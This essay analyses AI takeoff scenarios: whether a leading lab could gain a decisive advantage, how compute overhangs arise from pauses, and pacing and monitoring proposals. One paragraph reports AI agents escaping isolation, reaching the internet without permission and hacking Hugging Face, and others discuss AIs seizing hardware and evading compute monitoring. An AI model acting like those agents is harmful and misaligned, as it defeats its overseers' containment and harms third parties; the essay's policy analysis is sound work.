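*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that a project that keeps its innovations secret loses the income from selling them, and that a rival that sells its innovations may then outcompete it. According to the review, secrecy could still work because spies and imitators might have only a few years or months to copy one company during an AI takeoff, whereas they had decades to copy a whole economy during the Industrial Revolution.

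### Could the leader get more hardware?

A leader that can't keep its advantage for long could use it to acquire chips, most obviously by earning the money to buy them. If the leader's hardware grew fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending on compute, and its rivals' grew 2.6-fold, like the world total, closing a ninefold gap would take about five years. A head start measured in months would run out well before then.

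Renting is faster, but the machines that qualified for the Covenant-72B training run cost about $2.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price, a leader with a million H100-equivalents would pay about $175 billion a year to rent eight million more. That is over four times what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. The price would also rise, because the leader would be trying to rent almost a fifth of the world's AI chips.

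With a large enough lead, the leader could afford even to rent the extra chips. If its software does 20 times as much useful work on each chip, it can outbid companies that run ordinary software, and investors have a good reason to lend it the money. Most owners would be better off renting their chips to the leader than running their own models. But rivals that want to stay in the race might refuse, and governments could forbid foreign rentals. The leader might also have to sell access to its AI to pay the rent, which would give competitors more of its answers to train their own models on.

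An AI might also seize hardware, with or without the approval of the AI's owner. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated with each other, reached the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Parrack adds that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. These agents broke into websites and databases, which is much easier than controlling a large data centre for months while its owner, who can cut off the power, tries to get it back. An AI that instead took over many small machines could run copies of itself on them, but it would have trouble using them to train a large model.

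### Will there be anything left to take?

How much a leader can gain by any of these methods depends on the opportunities earlier AIs have left unexploited. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano expects earlier AIs that work for people to use up most of this "free energy".

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that free energy, meaning easy opportunities, depends on competence, so a world with none left for a human or a mediocre AI may still offer many to a superintelligence. He thinks the first superintelligence could outbid or crush all the mediocre AIs even if they had been spreading around the world for five years. He expects power to bring more power, since an AI that has stolen some chips can more easily steal others. He doesn't think a few intermediate generations of AI would prevent a takeover, because at least one of the steps between them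 would still be large enough to allow one.

Byrnes's last argument depends on the number of steps between today's AI and superintelligence. Suppose efficiency grows a millionfold in total (an invented figure), in equal steps, and each generation spreads to everyone before the next one appears. With three steps, each new system is 100 times as efficient as the ones already in use, which easily makes up for the pool having nine times the hardware. With five steps, it is about 16 times as efficient, which is still enough. With seven steps, it is only about seven times as efficient, so the pool stays ahead. Byrnes thinks progress gradual enough to prevent a takeover is implausible, but sevenfold steps don't seem far-fetched when efficiency has recently grown about sixfold a year and the best open models are less than a year behind.

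Even so, earlier AIs may leave many opportunities unused. People might not trust an AI to protect their nuclear weapons or redesign itself, and law-abiding AIs won't pursue opportunities that involve committing a crime. An AI without these restrictions could find plenty to exploit, even in a world full of capable systems.

### Would a lead bring control of the world?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called an actor's advantage decisive if it was "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an advantage might need to last only long enough to disarm everyone else. A 20-year lead in military technology has arguably been enough for a small country to defeat a large one. If AI made military research 40 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress. But the leader would also have to build the weapons, which takes factories and materials as well as designs.

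Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage much harder to gain. According to the summary of an interview that Luisa Rodriguez conducted for 80,000 Hours, a first strike would be an enormous gamble even if AI made it 95% effective, because a country with 1,000 warheads would still have 50. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where no AI-guided strike could reach them. Cyberattacks on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons may be more promising, and a very fast takeoff could leave a country no time to protect those networks. A rival that expected this might sabotage the front-runner's data centres first.

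### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, one that starts 50% larger stays 50% larger. But if AI and robots can build more AI and robots, growth may keep accelerating. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same path and output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

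Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc probably has to produce more than half of world output before it can stop trading and still outgrow the rest. That is possible, since Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 73% of the total. It would still depend on foreign suppliers such as ASML, and replacing them could severely reduce its output for a time.

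The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, so many of the new robots would be in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but this would make its own companies poorer and require unusually good coordination. A group of allies might manage it by extending today's export controls on chips.

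A single company is better coordinated than a country, but it starts with far less capital. The world's factories, buildings and machines are worth very roughly $400 trillion. Suppose a company has the only advanced AI for nine months and begins with $1 trillion of physical capital. If that capital doubles every month, the company ends with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world. If it doubles once a year, still extraordinarily fast, the company ends with $1.7 trillion.

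## Does slowing AI development build up an overhang?

Many people want AI development to slow down because faster progress leaves less time to respond to a leader. But a slowdown could lead to a sudden jump later. If chips keep accumulating while developers are barred from using them to train better models, a large backlog of hardware will become available for training when the restrictions end. Some conclude that steady progress now is safer.

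Jeffrey Heninger sets out this argument in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He imagines a worldwide five-year ban on making AI more capable. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Chips keep improving and accumulating during the ban.
2. The ban ends completely.
3. Developers can quickly turn the extra chips into much more capable AI.
4. A sudden rise in capabilities is more dangerous than a gradual one that starts earlier.

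If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be 2.6⁵ ≈ 119 times as large after five years. Since model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, developers could then train a model with 11 times as many parameters on 11 times as much text. Once training ended, the same chips could run the larger model and generate 11 times as many tokens as the earlier chips could with the smaller one.

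As in Shulman and Sandberg's case of late software, the danger is that several years of progress might happen in one year. That would leave safety researchers little time to work with the new models and society little time to get used to them.

### Altman's case for building AGI soon

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of this argument in a February 2023 blog post. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the passage. Altman thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. He expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and leave "less of a compute overhang", and a slow takeoff to give people more time to solve safety problems through experience. But he also expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical points.

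Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. One pointed out that if AGI came within a few years, companies would not yet have spent as much on chips as they could, so there would still be plenty of room for sudden growth. Another thought he was warning against a delay, because after ten years without work on AGI, chips might be so good that it could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. A reply distinguished ten years of continued research from a ten-year halt followed by a rush. AGI takes ten years either way, but developers use the chips as they arrive only if research continues. Altman's argument therefore supports avoiding a halt more than it supports hurrying.

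A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argued that this would add to the overhang he claimed to worry about. Even 1% of the sum would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. The criticism seems fair, because if a shortage of chips keeps takeoff slow, making them plentiful would remove that limit. Putting each new chip to work at once would help, but companies could still switch those chips to better software when it appeared.

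Altman has since come to support slowing down. In September 2026, he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). By the end of November, he wanted limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, with developers raising those limits as safety measures improved.

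### Does racing buy any safety?

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the argument for speed. They doubt that racing would keep progress gradual, because an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to run at great speed. They see plenty of room for AI to become more efficient, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. They add that once a large training run ends, its chips can be used to run many copies of the AI.

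These points show that a jump could happen even if developers race, but not that a pause would make the jump smaller. If chips had kept accumulating for five years, 119 times as much hardware would be available when the same breakthrough came.

Their main objection concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to care about what its designers intend. They argue that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that building more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve it. Soares has also argued that alignment research takes serial effort, which extra researchers can't replace. A five-year pause would provide five years for such work, whatever happened to the supply of chips. Altman expected researchers to learn mainly from increasingly capable systems. If so, they might achieve little during a pause. Much of the disagreement over the fourth premise is about which of these kinds of safety work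 matters more.

### Overhangs in other technologies

Heninger looked for precedents in two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and another with 21 case studies of technological progress. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then fast growth back towards the trend. He counted this pattern as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the later growth came from an input that had improved during the pause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

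The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. The Second World War had diverted industry to other work, but it had also sped up the development of jet engines, which private buyers couldn't easily get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years. It still didn't quite return to the old trend, and another pause followed.

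Other cases failed one of the tests. The graph for optical cables has the right shape, but progress paused for a technical reason, because moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth took three changes at once. Particle accelerators likewise stalled when a design reached its limits and advanced when physicists found a new one. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing methods improved. Heninger couldn't find comparable production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion of the study, adds navies between the world wars. Only the American navy grew in a roughly similar way, and its size probably depended more on international politics than on technology.

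The overhang argument can look odd when applied to nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope costs will fall tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If they followed the overhang argument, they would predict a millionfold fall, to where costs would be now had the 1960s trend continued.

Heninger concluded that overhangs are at least uncommon, and that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. One reason is that temporary bans rarely end completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and when the halt ended, strict guidelines replaced it. A ban also drives away investors and talented researchers, and the researchers may be especially slow to return.

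This evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of the technologies were interrupted by something external. A reader of the AI Impacts blog also objected that progress in most technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which will get cheaper with or without a pause. The land speed record, the only case in which Heninger found catch-up growth after an outside interruption, gives this objection some support, because aircraft makers paid to develop the missing engine while car racing stood still.

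### Who would keep buying the chips?

Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPU chips. Heninger therefore expects a pause in AI development to slow chip progress too. If a pause cut the growth of compute from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year, the world would have 3.7 times as much compute after five years as at the start, instead of 119 times.

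Investors already doubt that AI will earn enough to pay for its data centres. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A ban on better models would presumably make investors even more cautious.

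But AI companies could pause research and still use their chips to serve customers. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that these companies also need infrastructure to meet rapidly growing demand. When one buyer needs fewer chips, others can use them. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, describes how Anthropic returned rented chips in November and SpaceX cut its rents, which makes those chips cheaper for other renters. A pause would therefore slow the stockpile's growth much more readily than it would shrink the stockpile.

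### Pacing instead of pausing

The debate in 2026 is mostly about pacing, or improving AI more slowly without stopping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying. Safety researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the overhang argument is much weaker, because researchers would keep access to advanced models while capabilities rose slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves AI.

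Anthropic's first steps to slow AI development are too short to build up much of a hardware overhang. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI compute grows by about 12% in six weeks and 4% in 14 days. The 14-day wait would matter more if progress sped up, because it adds 8% to a six-month development cycle but doubles a two-week one.

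Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project propose a much larger change in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work, and publish audited figures on how they divide their compute. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

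The proposal does leave hardware that a company could switch back to capabilities research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 66 of them for this research, and grows its total to 260 in a year. With research capped at 20% of the total, it has 52 units for research at the end of the year. If the cap is then lifted, the company can return to its original 66% share at once, which gives it 172 units, 3.3 times as much. With a 15% cap, the increase would be 4.4-fold.

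Taking chips from customers would cost the company revenue and perhaps break contracts. That might normally deter it, but probably not if its AI could do a day of expert research for a few dollars. Published figures would at least expose the switch quickly, perhaps within two weeks. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that basic audits wouldn't withstand determined cheating, though they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

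Even so, this overhang is milder than one from a complete pause. The possible increase stays at 3.3-fold however long the limit lasts, because research gets a fixed share of a growing total. Customers also get more of today's AI, so companies and governments can adapt to it and use up some of the opportunities that a later system might exploit.

Algorithms would improve more slowly as well, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and for this reason Tadepalli favours regulations that restrict research compute. With Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute to 30% of its former level while keeping the same amount of labour reduces the pace of software progress to

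0.30^0.45 ≈ 58%.

If AIs do all the research and the cut reduces their number by the same proportion, the pace of research falls to 30%. The company would then return to full speed with worse algorithms than it would otherwise have had.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limiting results instead of inputs. As Kaplan describes the idea, companies would stop at agreed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. But they could still buy chips and look for better algorithms while they waited, so an overhang could build up at each limit. If the limit were on loss alone, they could also keep making models more capable through reinforcement learning.

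### Could small data centres escape the limits?

If governments enforce a slowdown by monitoring large data centres, the slowdown works only while dangerous models need such data centres. Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than access to compute. As algorithms improve, people can do more with any chips that escape the limits.

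This worry grew in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed how little compute its training runs had used. backslashN thought this was bad news for Plan A, one of the international schemes Larsen and Dean suggest as a lasting successor to their own. Under Plan A, developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs so little compute, unwatched clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier to run than Plan A assumes, so its pause couldn't last as long.

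If algorithms kept improving during a pause, a four-month run that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP and 25,000 H100s would need fewer and fewer chips:

| Length of pause | H100s needed if efficiency grows 3× a year | H100s needed if efficiency grows 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 year | 8,300 | 4,200 |
| 2 years | 2,800 | 690 |
| 3 years | 930 | 120 |

The later figures are probably too low, since some of the biggest improvements help less on smaller computers. But a small project would no longer have to discover the efficient methods itself, because Plan A would publish them.

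Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He expects that matching Fable 5.2 would take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the newest methods. A modest training run for one of Anthropic's weaker models therefore doesn't show that a small hidden cluster could train a model as capable as Anthropic's strongest. This is a good reason to think monitoring can still work today, but it may not hold for long, because algorithms are improving several-fold a year.

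Regulators could also watch smaller runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. When efficiency grows sixfold a year, a threshold ten times lower makes up for

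ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

of progress, after which regulators would have to lower it again.

### Which slowdowns would store up a jump?

Whether a slowdown creates an overhang depends on what keeps growing while developers can't use it. The table compares several two-year restrictions, assuming that chips grow 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold a year unless restricted. The last column shows the most that effective compute for developing better AI could rise soon after the restriction ends.

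| Restriction | What builds up | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs only | Chips and algorithms | 240× |
| Ban on all capabilities research, while companies keep buying chips for customers | Chips | 6.8× |
| Capabilities research limited to 20% of compute instead of 66% | Chips that serve customers | 3.3× |
| Halt to new chips, while research continues | Nothing, because developers use improvements as they find them | None |
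| Halt to both new chips and research | Nothing | None |

The first figure is an upper limit, because a ban on large runs would also prevent many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The last two restrictions avoid a jump because, once factories are allowed to sell new chips again, the supply can grow only as fast as they make them.

Governments could also lift a restriction gradually. If they let developers increase effective compute by about 26% a month, even a 240-fold backlog would take two years to release. But this requires the restriction to end by agreement. If it ends because a country withdraws or a secret project succeeds, nobody will be able to control the release. A ban that covers only large training runs is especially likely to end this way, because better algorithms both add to the backlog and make secret projects easier.
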